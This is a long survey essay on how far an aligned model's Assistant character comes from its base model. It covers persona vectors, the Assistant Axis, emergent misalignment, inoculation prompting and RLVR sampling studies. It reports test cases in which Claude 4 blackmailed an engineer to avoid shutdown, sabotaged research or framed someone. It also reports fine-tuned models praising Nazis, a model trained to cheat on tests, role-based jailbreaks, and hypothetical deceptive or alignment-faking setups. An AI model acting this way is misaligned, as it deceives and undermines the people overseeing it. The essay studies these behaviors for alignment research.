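If a model represents characters internally, researchers should be able to find them in its activations. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues did this for single traits, starting from nothing more than a description of the trait in ordinary language. As Lambert explains, the method compares two groups of responses, one that shows the trait and one that doesn't. The persona vector is the difference between the groups' average activations:

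v = (average activations with the trait) − (average activations without it)

A developer can steer the model with v. To see whether the trait is becoming stronger, the developer can instead measure how far the activations point along v, without changing them.

According to Marks and colleagues, the vectors for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts cause the behaviors they are named after. System prompts, examples in the conversation and further training can all shift a model along these vectors. This matters to the dispute over editing because a prompt can only use what the network already contains. If training makes a model sycophantic by shifting it along the same vector as a prompt does, training looks much more like selecting a trait than building one.

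A trait's vector could still be a product of earlier post-training. Breaking the vectors into finer features gives evidence against this. The vector for evil splits into features such as psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, which are active on pretraining documents that contain those things. That connects the trait to human writing, but examining the base model would be a more direct test.

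### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *The Assistant Axis*, using whole characters instead of single traits. They had three aligned models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from editor and consultant to jester and leviathan. For each role, each model answered the same 240 questions under five different instructions, which gave 1,200 responses. Another model discarded responses that didn't express the role, and the team averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector for the role. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these vectors varied most.

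The strongest direction was almost the same in all three models, and the roles' positions along it correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. Bards, ghosts and other fanciful characters were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. The team also placed each model's default Assistant on a scale from 0 to 1 that covered the range of the roles. The Assistant was only 0.03 from the nearer end on the strongest direction, but between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end on the others.

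The team defined the Assistant Axis as the default Assistant's average activations minus the average for fully played roles, then shifted the models' activations along it. When asked to act as a debugger, Qwen normally still gives its name as Qwen. When pushed away from the Assistant, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger pushes often produced mystical or theatrical prose. Prompts that assign the models a malicious role normally drew harmful answers between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time. Pushing the models towards the Assistant made these answers much less likely.

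Marks and colleagues conclude that post-training doesn't create the axis, because the same one exists in the pretrained counterparts. Two experiments by Lu and colleagues support a slightly weaker claim. In the first, they gave the base version of Gemma 2 27B role-playing responses written by its aligned version, and the main directions in the base model's activations were nearly identical to the aligned model's. The base model therefore distinguished the characters much as the aligned model did when reading the responses, but this doesn't quite show that it would write as them. Such a match may also be common among models trained on similar text, as the earlier comparisons between unrelated models suggest.

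The second experiment tested the axis's effect on base models. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the aligned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base versions' activations. The base models then completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", 400 times for each opening at each steering strength. When steered towards the Assistant, the models wrote more often as supportive professionals such as therapists and consultants, and mentioned a spiritual or religious purpose far less often. They also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful.

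Steering alone is weak evidence of inheritance, as the baking example showed, but the completions here make inheritance more plausible. The vector mostly brought out helpful people, a category the base model must have learned from text. If it had simply carried a finished chatbot into the base model, we would expect completions about being an AI. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant mainly inherits from such helpful human characters and that post-training adds further associations, including that it is an AI. Some effects differed between the two base models, so the axis isn't simply a universal measure of helpfulness. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and curious.

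Keeman also claims that persona selection is directly supported by the finding that probes detect emotions equally well in base and aligned models. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an Assistant built from scratch in post-training would still benefit from the base model's concepts of emotion. We would therefore expect to find those concepts in the aligned model under either view. The characters the base model can play are more relevant to the dispute.

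Lu and colleagues also found that post-training leaves models only loosely attached to the Assistant. They had other models play users in 100 conversations per topic, each up to 15 turns long. The aligned models stayed near the Assistant when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI. The user's latest message predicted between 53% and 77% of the variation in the model's position, but hardly any of the change from its previous position. So the model's position seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on a gradual loss of the Assistant character.

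Harmful answers became more likely as the model's activations moved away from the Assistant along the axis, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). For example, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful answers. Preventing the activations from falling below the Assistant's typical level cut harmful responses to role-based attacks by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on tests of mathematics, knowledge, instruction-following and emotional understanding.

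Evaluators can't treat this drift as a return to the base model. The axis is one direction, and all the variation among roles accounts for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary conversations. The experiments also used models without reasoning training or, in Qwen's case, with reasoning mode switched off. The results therefore don't show how well the axis describes an assistant after long reinforcement learning, when inherited characters should matter least on the new-policy view.

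### The coin-flip test

Post-training mostly trains the Assistant's turns. If it only taught the model about one character, the text the model writes as anyone else should be much the same as before, and often it is. When Marks and colleagues left out the chat formatting and asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats, it treated the request as part of a programming notebook and continued with the file's metadata, as a base model might.

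They also found a clear exception. They wrote a message in which a user proposes to flip a coin to decide which of two tasks Claude will do. If it lands heads, Claude is to calculate the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, one of its most preferred tasks. If it lands tails, Claude is to help poison a city's water supply, one of its least preferred. The message breaks off just before the user reports the result, and the model has to continue it.

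A neutral predictor of text would give heads and tails about the same probability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The team repeated the test with every pairing of five preferred and five dispreferred tasks, then swapped heads and tails for each pairing, for 50 prompts in total. Sonnet 4.5 consistently favored the result that led to the preferred task, while its base model typically gave that result a probability of around 50%.

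This is strong evidence against strict conditioning, at least in its simplest form, because the words are the user's and the Assistant's preferences don't affect how a coin lands. The base model saw the same prompts, so the preference must also have come from training after that checkpoint.

It is less clear what the model learned. In the published example, the task Claude dislikes is also dangerous, so a general tendency to avoid dangerous text would give the same result. Testing pairs of harmless tasks, one that Claude likes and one that it finds tedious, would help separate the two explanations.

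Something like a general aversion does exist. When Marks and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the start of a list of instructions for producing anthrax, with no user and no Assistant, it always changed the subject. They report that aligned models strongly resist writing certain extremely harmful content, even outside the Assistant's turns. But in the small assistants that Minder and colleagues trained, refusals broke down without the chat template. How far alignment reaches beyond the Assistant's turns evidently varies with the model and its training. For any one model, an evaluator would also want to know how the base model continues the same list, because the developer may have removed such material from the pretraining text.

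### What might lie behind the Assistant

Marks and colleagues use these cases to compare several accounts of where an aligned model's goals come from. In the account at one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a program and has no goals of its own. This account allows for a few simple additions, such as a filter that blocks certain content. It attributes the coin flips to leakage, meaning that training made the Assistant's traits more common in everything the model writes.

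At the other extreme is the view that the network is itself an agent and plays the Assistant for its own reasons. People usually picture it as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, behind a friendly mask. On this view, the coin flips show that the network has preferences similar to the Assistant's. The poem about cats is evidence against a strong version, because an agent with stable goals would presumably pursue them outside conversations too, and aligned models usually show no sign of this.

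A third account adds a simple mechanism, called a router, that chooses between characters. Suppose a developer trains a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The base model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Training could produce a version of Alice who lies, or it could teach the model to answer as Bob when asked about the Olympics and as Alice otherwise. In the second case, the system deceives its users although neither character lies. A probe that detects lying characters might find nothing, and studying Alice and Bob in the base model wouldn't reveal the rule for switching between them.

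In other accounts, the extra influence comes from the pretraining text. Another humanlike character might be playing the Assistant, as when a model pretends to accept a training objective to protect its values. Or the network might be continuing a story in which a helpful assistant later turns bad, without the Assistant planning this.

| Account | Where goals come from | What the base model can explain |
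|---|---|---|
| Operating system | The Assistant | Most of the Assistant's traits |
| Router | The characters, and a rule for choosing among them | Each character, but not the rule |
| Actor | A second character who plays the Assistant | Both characters, if the evaluator finds the second |
| Story | The plot the network expects | The plots it is likely to follow |
| Shoggoth | The network itself | The Assistant's manner, but little about the real goals |

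These accounts leave out the possibility that reinforcement learning could keep changing the Assistant until it no longer resembles any character in the pretraining text. There would then be no second agent and no router, and knowing the Assistant would be enough to predict the aligned model, but the base model would still explain the Assistant poorly. So evidence that the Assistant explains the aligned model doesn't show that the base model explains the Assistant.

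Marks and colleagues argue that training will usually reuse existing characters because reuse is the easiest way to meet the training objective. A base model can already represent agents with many different goals, and developers mostly reward behavior that a helpful, knowledgeable person could show. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones into wings, flippers and hands. The argument depends on how well a humanlike character fits the objective. It would be weaker for a model trained to run hundreds of factories from sensor data, and it may already be weaker for training that rewards only the result of a long task.

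Marks and colleagues cite mixed evidence on how much post-training can add. In one study, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining text. In another, small pretrained models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. Developers greatly expanded post-training during 2025, and Marks and colleagues' intuition was that the persona selection model still predicted behavior as well as before. They wrote this in February 2026, before another year of larger training runs.

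### Whether training changes a whole character

If post-training develops a character, what the model learns in one setting should affect its behavior in others. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using a failure the company had found in Claude 4. In fictional scenarios where the model used software tools on its own, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed somebody for a crime.

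The team gave Claude Sonnet 4 further supervised training on different sets of conversations. One set placed the assistant in dilemmas much like those in the test and showed it behaving well. In another, the user rather than the assistant faced an ethical problem and asked for advice, and the assistant gave a thoughtful answer in line with Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Misaligned behavior in the test |
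|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Good behavior in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting | – | 19% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of dilemmas similar to the test, and it took about a twenty-eighth as much text. Its effects also generalized more widely, since the model trained on it did best on an automated audit of other kinds of misbehavior. Training on the similar dilemmas had much narrower effects. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such dilemmas, hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from them.

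These results make sense if the model learns about a character. An assistant that ignores a chance to commit blackmail might be principled or might not have noticed it, so the example is weak evidence of which character is speaking. An assistant that explains why blackmail would be wrong is much more likely to be principled. But the last row of the table shows that giving ethical advice wasn't enough by itself. The large improvement appeared only after Claude rewrote each answer to follow the constitution more closely. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the model learned to reason about ethics and applied that skill in the test, without any change in the character it plays.

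Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change the Assistant's background by training a base model on documents about the constitution and stories in which AI systems behave admirably, then on ordinary chat. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the constitution documents also lasted through reinforcement learning. OpenAI had earlier found little lasting benefit from documents about aligned AI, but its reinforcement learning covered mathematics, code and reasoning. Anthropic used tasks meant to make the model harmless, so its later training supported the same behavior as the documents.

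They believe the original misbehavior came from the base model. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of chat, so when the model was given tools in a dramatic scenario, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining from stories about AI. In one of their tests, Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as we would expect if safety training had mainly changed the character called Claude.

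Their case against the alternative, that other post-training had encouraged the misbehavior, is less secure. They reject it because alignment improved during their reinforcement-learning runs. Those runs used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so the improvement doesn't rule out that training on other skills encouraged the misbehavior. The success of the stories doesn't rule it out either, since training on them can reduce misbehavior whatever its source.

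Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) was less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey coauthored both the persona selection model and *The Assistant Axis*, so he isn't hostile to the idea.

The two reports conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues found their best data by trying many variants, and the obvious first attempt barely worked. They used Claude Sonnet 4 and models of a similar or smaller class, while Lindsey was writing about the state of the field at the end of 2026. Training can therefore change behavior widely in favorable cases even if it usually doesn't. The difference may depend partly on what the model was trained on beforehand. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining*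 that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on which description of the Assistant they were trained on first.

Poor generalization still counts against the simplest form of persona selection. If the Assistant were one coherent character, training it to be honest in conversation should also affect how it reports on a coding task. Defenders can reply that the model has learned several versions of the Assistant, or one that behaves differently when it has tools. Kutasov and colleagues found a hint of this: their models described "Claude's" beliefs differently from their own, and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. But each added version makes the theory less useful for prediction, because an evaluator has to know which version will appear.

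The base model's characters are most useful to an evaluator for predicting behavior in situations that post-training didn't cover, where the model may fall back on those characters. To find those situations, the evaluator has to know what the post-training data contained. Anthropic could work out that Claude 4's safety data had almost no examples with tools, but an outside auditor would have had to guess.

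## Reading emergent misalignment as evidence about the base model

Kutasov and colleagues used a narrow set of good examples to improve a model's behavior in general. Training on a narrow set of bad examples can also make a model misbehave on subjects the examples didn't cover, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Many take this as support for the edit view, reasoning that a little training could bring out a villain only if the model had already learned to play one from its pretraining text. The experiments give good evidence that the model could play a villain before it saw the bad examples, but much weaker evidence that it learned to do so in pretraining.

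### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment in 2025, after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flawed code, and the replies didn't mention the flaws. When asked about other things, the fine-tuned model sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or lied about facts. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. It was about 20% on eight questions picked afterwards because they produced interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

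Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe the two control datasets from the original study.

| Dataset | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Help with a coding task | Flawed code, without a warning | Yes |
| Secure | Help with the same task | Sound code | No |
| Educational | Flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | The same flawed code | No |

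The educational dataset is the more informative control. Its replies are identical to those in the insecure dataset, so learning to write flawed code can't be enough to cause the broad change. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request explains the code without implying bad intentions. But later work found that training on the educational data can also cause some misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on this data and placed the test questions within a note about preparing materials for a class. The model gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, although it gave almost none to the plain questions. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%.

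It was reasonable to expect a narrow change, since none of the training examples concerned politics or medicine, and a model that changed only its coding habits would have fitted them just as well. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) note in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that we would describe the task as producing insecure code but the result as being generally evil, which are quite different concepts. The breadth of the change suggests that the network doesn't store these behaviors separately.

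Emergent misalignment is real but far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on the insecure code and found consistent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment scores in all four of the large model families it tested. The usual tests are also crude. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues compared 8 models and 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. They also warn that such tests can count a loss of ability as misalignment.

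### The "toxic persona" feature

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI first tried a wider range of training data. They generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained GPT-4o on wrong answers. Training on wrong answers from any of these fields produced broad misalignment, but training on correct answers to the same questions did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank.

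To find what had changed inside the model, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from a sample of GPT-4o's pretraining text. They ran the original and misaligned models on 44 test questions and ranked the autoencoder's 2.1 million features by how much more active each was in the misaligned models. They then steered with the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

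Of these ten features, the one named "toxic persona" had the greatest effect. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misbehavior. In pretraining documents, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also activates on jailbreaks that ask the model to take on a persona. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

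Wang and colleagues propose an explanation close to the persona selection model: fine-tuning strengthens whichever characters from pretraining make the bad answers more probable, and the misbehavior spreads because those characters also behave badly elsewhere. Two further results fit this account. Reinforcement learning that rewarded a reasoning model for bad answers also caused broad misalignment, although a reward carries much less information than a written answer, and some of the resulting models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their reasoning. A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned after supervised fine-tuning as the ordinary version, so the effect can't be only a loss of safety training.

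The change was also easy to reverse, at least partly. Wang and colleagues trained the insecure-code model for 35 more steps on secure code, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. The same amount of training on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. But after longer training, the model given health advice wrote insecure code more often than the one given secure code. Good examples from another field had apparently suppressed the broad misbehavior without undoing what the model had learned.

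Later studies make re-alignment look less impressive. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated cycles of bad and good training and found that most of the rapid recovery disappeared once they controlled for response length. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of harmless conversation, after which it passed the standard test. When a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, as in a coding task, the rate of misaligned answers was about ten times higher, though still only 0.41%. A model can score normally and still retain effects of the bad training, as the reversed models did in the earlier experiments on weights.

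### Tracing the features to web documents

If such features come from pretraining, researchers should be able to find the kind of text that produced them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried this with four open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They trained each model on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers were then misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good advice.

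They selected about 30 features per model that training on bad advice had strengthened and whose descriptions sounded relevant. About a fifth of these induced misalignment when added to a well-behaved model. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% after fine-tuning. Features picked at random from the same pool had almost no effect. Strengthening features that the bad advice had weakened also reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. For instance, boosting a feature for claims about being an assistant cut a Llama model's rate of misaligned answers from 23% to under 2%. So fine-tuning had partly weakened the Assistant persona as well as strengthened a harmful one.

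The team then ran the models on a million web documents and ranked them by how strongly they activated each harmful feature. Stories and fan pages about villains came up repeatedly, as did accounts of domination and abuse. Features for sarcasm responded to a mocking tone across many subjects. The models' pretraining data isn't public, so these documents came from an open collection that probably resembles it. The rankings show what kind of text activates each feature, but they don't establish which text created it.

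To test whether such documents could cause misalignment, Vetter and colleagues turned them into training examples.

| Training examples for Gemma 3 27B | Highest rate of misaligned answers | Incoherent answers at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents, cleaned up and paired with a suitable question | 4.6% | 32% |
| New questions and answers written by a model from the same documents | 10.4% | 9.6% |

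The villain stories alone were therefore not enough. Model-written examples based on randomly chosen documents had a weaker effect than those based on the villain documents, so the content mattered too. Vetter and colleagues can't tell whether the model-written examples had more effect than the stories because of their question-and-answer structure or because of something about the way models write. They suggest that model-written answers may attach an existing character to the assistant's role, which a web page about a villain doesn't do.

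Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that training on human writing can cause emergent misalignment. They trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. Both sets caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. Since these were answers to questions, structure looks like the better explanation. But it is hard to see why a good chemistry answer would suggest a villainous character. Some of what researchers call emergent misalignment may be the loss of earlier safety training, which almost any further training can cause.

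### Does the evidence reach the base model?

Nearly all these experiments start from a finished assistant. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives the usual reason, that people mostly adapt aligned models in practice. The experiments therefore measure change from the aligned model. When steering brings out a villainous persona in that model, the persona must predate the bad examples, but it could have come from pretraining, midtraining or post-training. A feature that responds to jailbreaks may well come partly from safety training. Kassem and colleagues found two important features in their misaligned models, one for harmful behavior and one that controls refusals. The refusal feature looks much more like a product of post-training.

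The method is also biased toward inherited features. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can only show which existing features became stronger or weaker. A feature that formed during fine-tuning would not be in the autoencoder's dictionary, so the search could not have found it.

A more direct test is to train a pretrained model on the bad examples. Schreiber and Goldstein did this in their survey, and tested the models with 240 unfinished sentences that both kinds of model can complete. Another model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table shows how much lower the scores were after training on insecure code than after training on secure code, in two runs with different random seeds.

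| Starting model | Gap, first run | Gap, second run | Last step before misalignment appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, aligned | 3.06 | 4.42 | 8 in both runs |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, pretrained | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 | 36 |
| Qwen3 30B, pretrained | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 | 32 |

So a model can become misaligned in this way without ever having been an assistant, which is some evidence for the edit view. But the pretrained DeepSeek model changed less than its aligned version, and much later in a run of about 40 steps. If post-training had merely suppressed a villainous character that the base model could already play, we would expect the base model to become misaligned at least as easily. Perhaps the bad code does more damage when the model already has one well-defined Assistant character to change. A more mundane explanation is that aligned models had more room to decline,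 since models with better initial scores generally lost more. Two base models with two runs each are too few to tell which explanation is right.

To test whether misaligned models behave like the pretrained models they descend from, Zhang and colleagues gave both the same questions and compared how harmless the answers were. The average scores usually differed, and the two models' scores on individual questions correlated only weakly, at about 0.3 on average, which explains about 9% of the variation. A misaligned assistant is evidently not just its base model with the alignment removed. Even the weak correlation may reflect the questions more than the shared ancestry, because some questions tend to elicit harmful answers from any model. Zhang and colleagues suggest using an unrelated pretrained model as a control, but haven't done so.

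Other work from 2026 examines why training produces broad misalignment when a narrow change would fit the examples. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), Soligo and colleagues found that different kinds of bad training data push models towards the same internal direction for general misalignment. They argue that this broad solution is more stable than a narrow one, fits the training data better, and has more influence on how the model processes pretraining text. Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by varying the learning rate schedule. In their larger tests, no schedule improved the alignment score by more than about 5 points out of 100 without worsening the fit to the bad examples.

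Probably the best available argument for a link to pretraining concerns what is easy for the network to learn. If pretraining made a general distinction between good and bad conduct useful for predicting text, fine-tuning can reuse that distinction more easily than it can build a special rule about code. This argument doesn't require the base model to contain a particular villainous character.

### Counting the evidence for a malicious character

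The strict conditioning view implies a quantitative prediction. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the odds that the assistant is malicious start at 1 to 10,000, and that a malicious assistant is 1.5 times as likely as an honest one to write each flawed program. Each example then multiplies the odds by 1.5.

| Examples seen | Odds that the assistant is malicious | Probability |
|---|---|---|
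| 0 | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 1 to 173 | 0.6% |
| 23 | 1.1 to 1 | 53% |
| 34 | 97 to 1 | 99% |

After 6,000 examples, the odds would be at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to one. Real models behave quite differently. By step 8, the aligned DeepSeek model had been trained on about 1,000 examples and had learned at least 93% of the coding task, but it showed no measurable broad misalignment. GPT-4o was trained on all 6,000 and still gave mostly aligned answers.

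Assuming that each example provides weaker evidence doesn't solve the problem. If each example multiplied the odds by 1.0013, the probability could be 20% after 6,000 examples, but it would then be above 99% after 12,000. Intermediate rates would appear only if training happened to stop at the right time, yet researchers find them with many models and datasets.

A defender of conditioning has two better replies. First, a malicious character needn't give a malicious answer every time, especially to a remark such as "I feel bored", so the rate of bad answers understates the probability of the character. Second, a careless but otherwise decent programmer would also write bad code. If the careless character starts out four times as probable as the malicious one and both are equally likely to write the code in the examples, the probability of the malicious one will settle at 20%, however many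 examples follow.

That would explain a partial rate, but not its timing. The share of malice should reach its final level as soon as the model predicts flawed code, but Schreiber and Goldstein found that it rose after the model had nearly mastered the task. They also found that training GPT-4o with a learning rate about 3% as large removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. In Bayesian inference, the conclusion depends on the evidence, not on a learning rate.

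Putting the bad examples in the prompt comes closer to literal conditioning, because the weights don't change. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study by Afonin and colleagues in which examples of bad medical or security advice produced misaligned answers 2% to 17% of the time, while examples of insecure code produced none. A prompt holds far fewer examples than a training set, but a few dozen should have been plenty by the arithmetic above.

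Conditioning better explains the results of training on mixed data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate rose to 25% when the system prompt asked for a Python string. The harmless conversations are evidence against the hypothesis that the assistant is always malicious, but not against the hypothesis that it is malicious only when it writes code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for poisonous fish dishes and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

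Strict conditioning therefore doesn't correctly describe how much a model changes or when, although it often predicts the direction of the change. The looser claim, that training strengthens characters the model already represents, is consistent with all of these results. But it is much less useful to an evaluator, because it doesn't predict how many bad examples are too many.

### Inoculation prompting

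If training on bad examples causes broad misalignment because of what the examples imply about the assistant, then supplying another explanation for them during training should prevent it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this by adding a system prompt such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every example of insecure code. They trained the model as usual and removed the prompt for testing. The model still wrote insecure code, but its broad misalignment almost disappeared.

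The prompt's meaning mattered. A prompt that described the subtle errors in the code also worked, while a similar one that said only that the model writes code for users did not. Wichers and colleagues, in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that the more strongly a prompt brings out a trait before training, the better it tends to protect against learning that trait.

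*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses the idea in terms of the reference policy. A prompt that asks for bad behavior makes the bad reply more probable under the starting model, which leaves less for training to change. In the toy example, the factor of 1.5 falls towards 1, and thousands of examples barely change the odds.

Tan and colleagues also showed that protection can depend on what a model learned earlier. They taught a small Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capital letters. They then trained it on answers in capitalised Spanish. With "You are Bob" as the system prompt, the model learned the capitals but not the Spanish, almost as if the prompt had asked for Spanish directly. The corresponding prompt for Alice worked less well. The researchers know where the association came from because they trained the model on it, and it changed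 what the model learned from later training. Nobody has shown as clearly where the link between bad code and malice comes from.

Inoculation does not cleanly confirm the conditioning view, though. One of Tan and colleagues' datasets contained only odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on it caused some misalignment, which the "evil assistant" prompt prevented even though nothing in the data was malicious. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work that attributes part of the protection to using any fixed prompt during training. The model may simply learn to misbehave when that prompt is present.

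Prompts can also still trigger the misbehavior. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models became misaligned again under harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". In another test, they inoculated models against a Hitler persona by telling them during training to adopt an unexpected character. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" then brought the persona back. If the models had been inferring who was speaking, this instruction should have made the Hitler persona less likely. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt revives the behavior more strongly when it puts the model in an internal state like the one it was in during training, and that this similarity is a better predictor than similar wording.

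Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether earlier training could replace a prompt that says cheating is acceptable. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which the model could pass only by cheating. Learning to cheat made the model broadly misaligned, except when a prompt said that cheating was acceptable. They then trained a fresh copy on about 56,000 synthetic documents with much the same message. This copy came to describe cheating favorably and defended that view in debates. But after the same reinforcement learning, it was more misaligned than the model that had not been trained on the documents.

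On the strict conditioning view, it shouldn't matter much whether a model gets the same information from a prompt or from its training data. Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because they had to override an existing association between cheating and malice. Documents that linked cheating to new ethical stances did shape what the model became. The association evidently persisted through about 200 million tokens of contrary text, which fits the idea that it was learned early and from a lot of data. But the experiment started from an Instruct model, so the association could also have come from post-training that treated cheating as bad behavior. Repeating the experiment from Llama's pretrained checkpoint would help distinguish these explanations.

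## Testing whether reinforcement learning went beyond the base model

Jose and Stastny used a very short run of reinforcement learning, on 103 coding problems, to teach a model to cheat. On the new-policy view, the base model should matter least after long runs, when reward has had time to produce behavior that the pretraining text would not predict. Such a change is hard to measure in a model's values, but it is simpler to test for in mathematics and code, where answers can be checked. Reinforcement learning has added something if the trained model solves problems that its base model practically never solves, but it may only have made an existing ability more reliable if the base model also solves them given enough attempts.

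### Sampling both models many times

Researchers usually measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

They average pass@k over a set of problems and compare the two models as k grows. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At large k, the score depends almost entirely on whether a model ever solves a problem, rather than how often it does.

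In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this test to challenge the belief that RLVR teaches models new ways to reason. They compared pretrained Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on maths problems directly after pretraining. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts. In a separate training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. They concluded that RLVR makes a model sample good solutions more efficiently, but that its reasoning stays within the limits of its base model.

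*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) reports a similar pattern for Qwen2.5-7B on olympiad-level problems. The figures for the trained model are averages over three runs.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 25.1% |
| 4 | 22.4% | 36.8% |
| 16 | 39.2% | 49.6% |
| 64 | 57.8% | 60.8% |
| 256 | 69.1% | 68.3% |

The base model needs four to five attempts to match one attempt by the trained model. At k = 256 the base model leads, but only by about as much as results vary between training runs. It is therefore safer to conclude that the two models solve about the same number of problems than that training did harm overall.

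Some of the base models' success at large k could be luck. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 grade-school problems. On AIME, it had at least one for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model did for four of six. Luck evidently doesn't explain most of the base models' success, though the AIME sample is very small.

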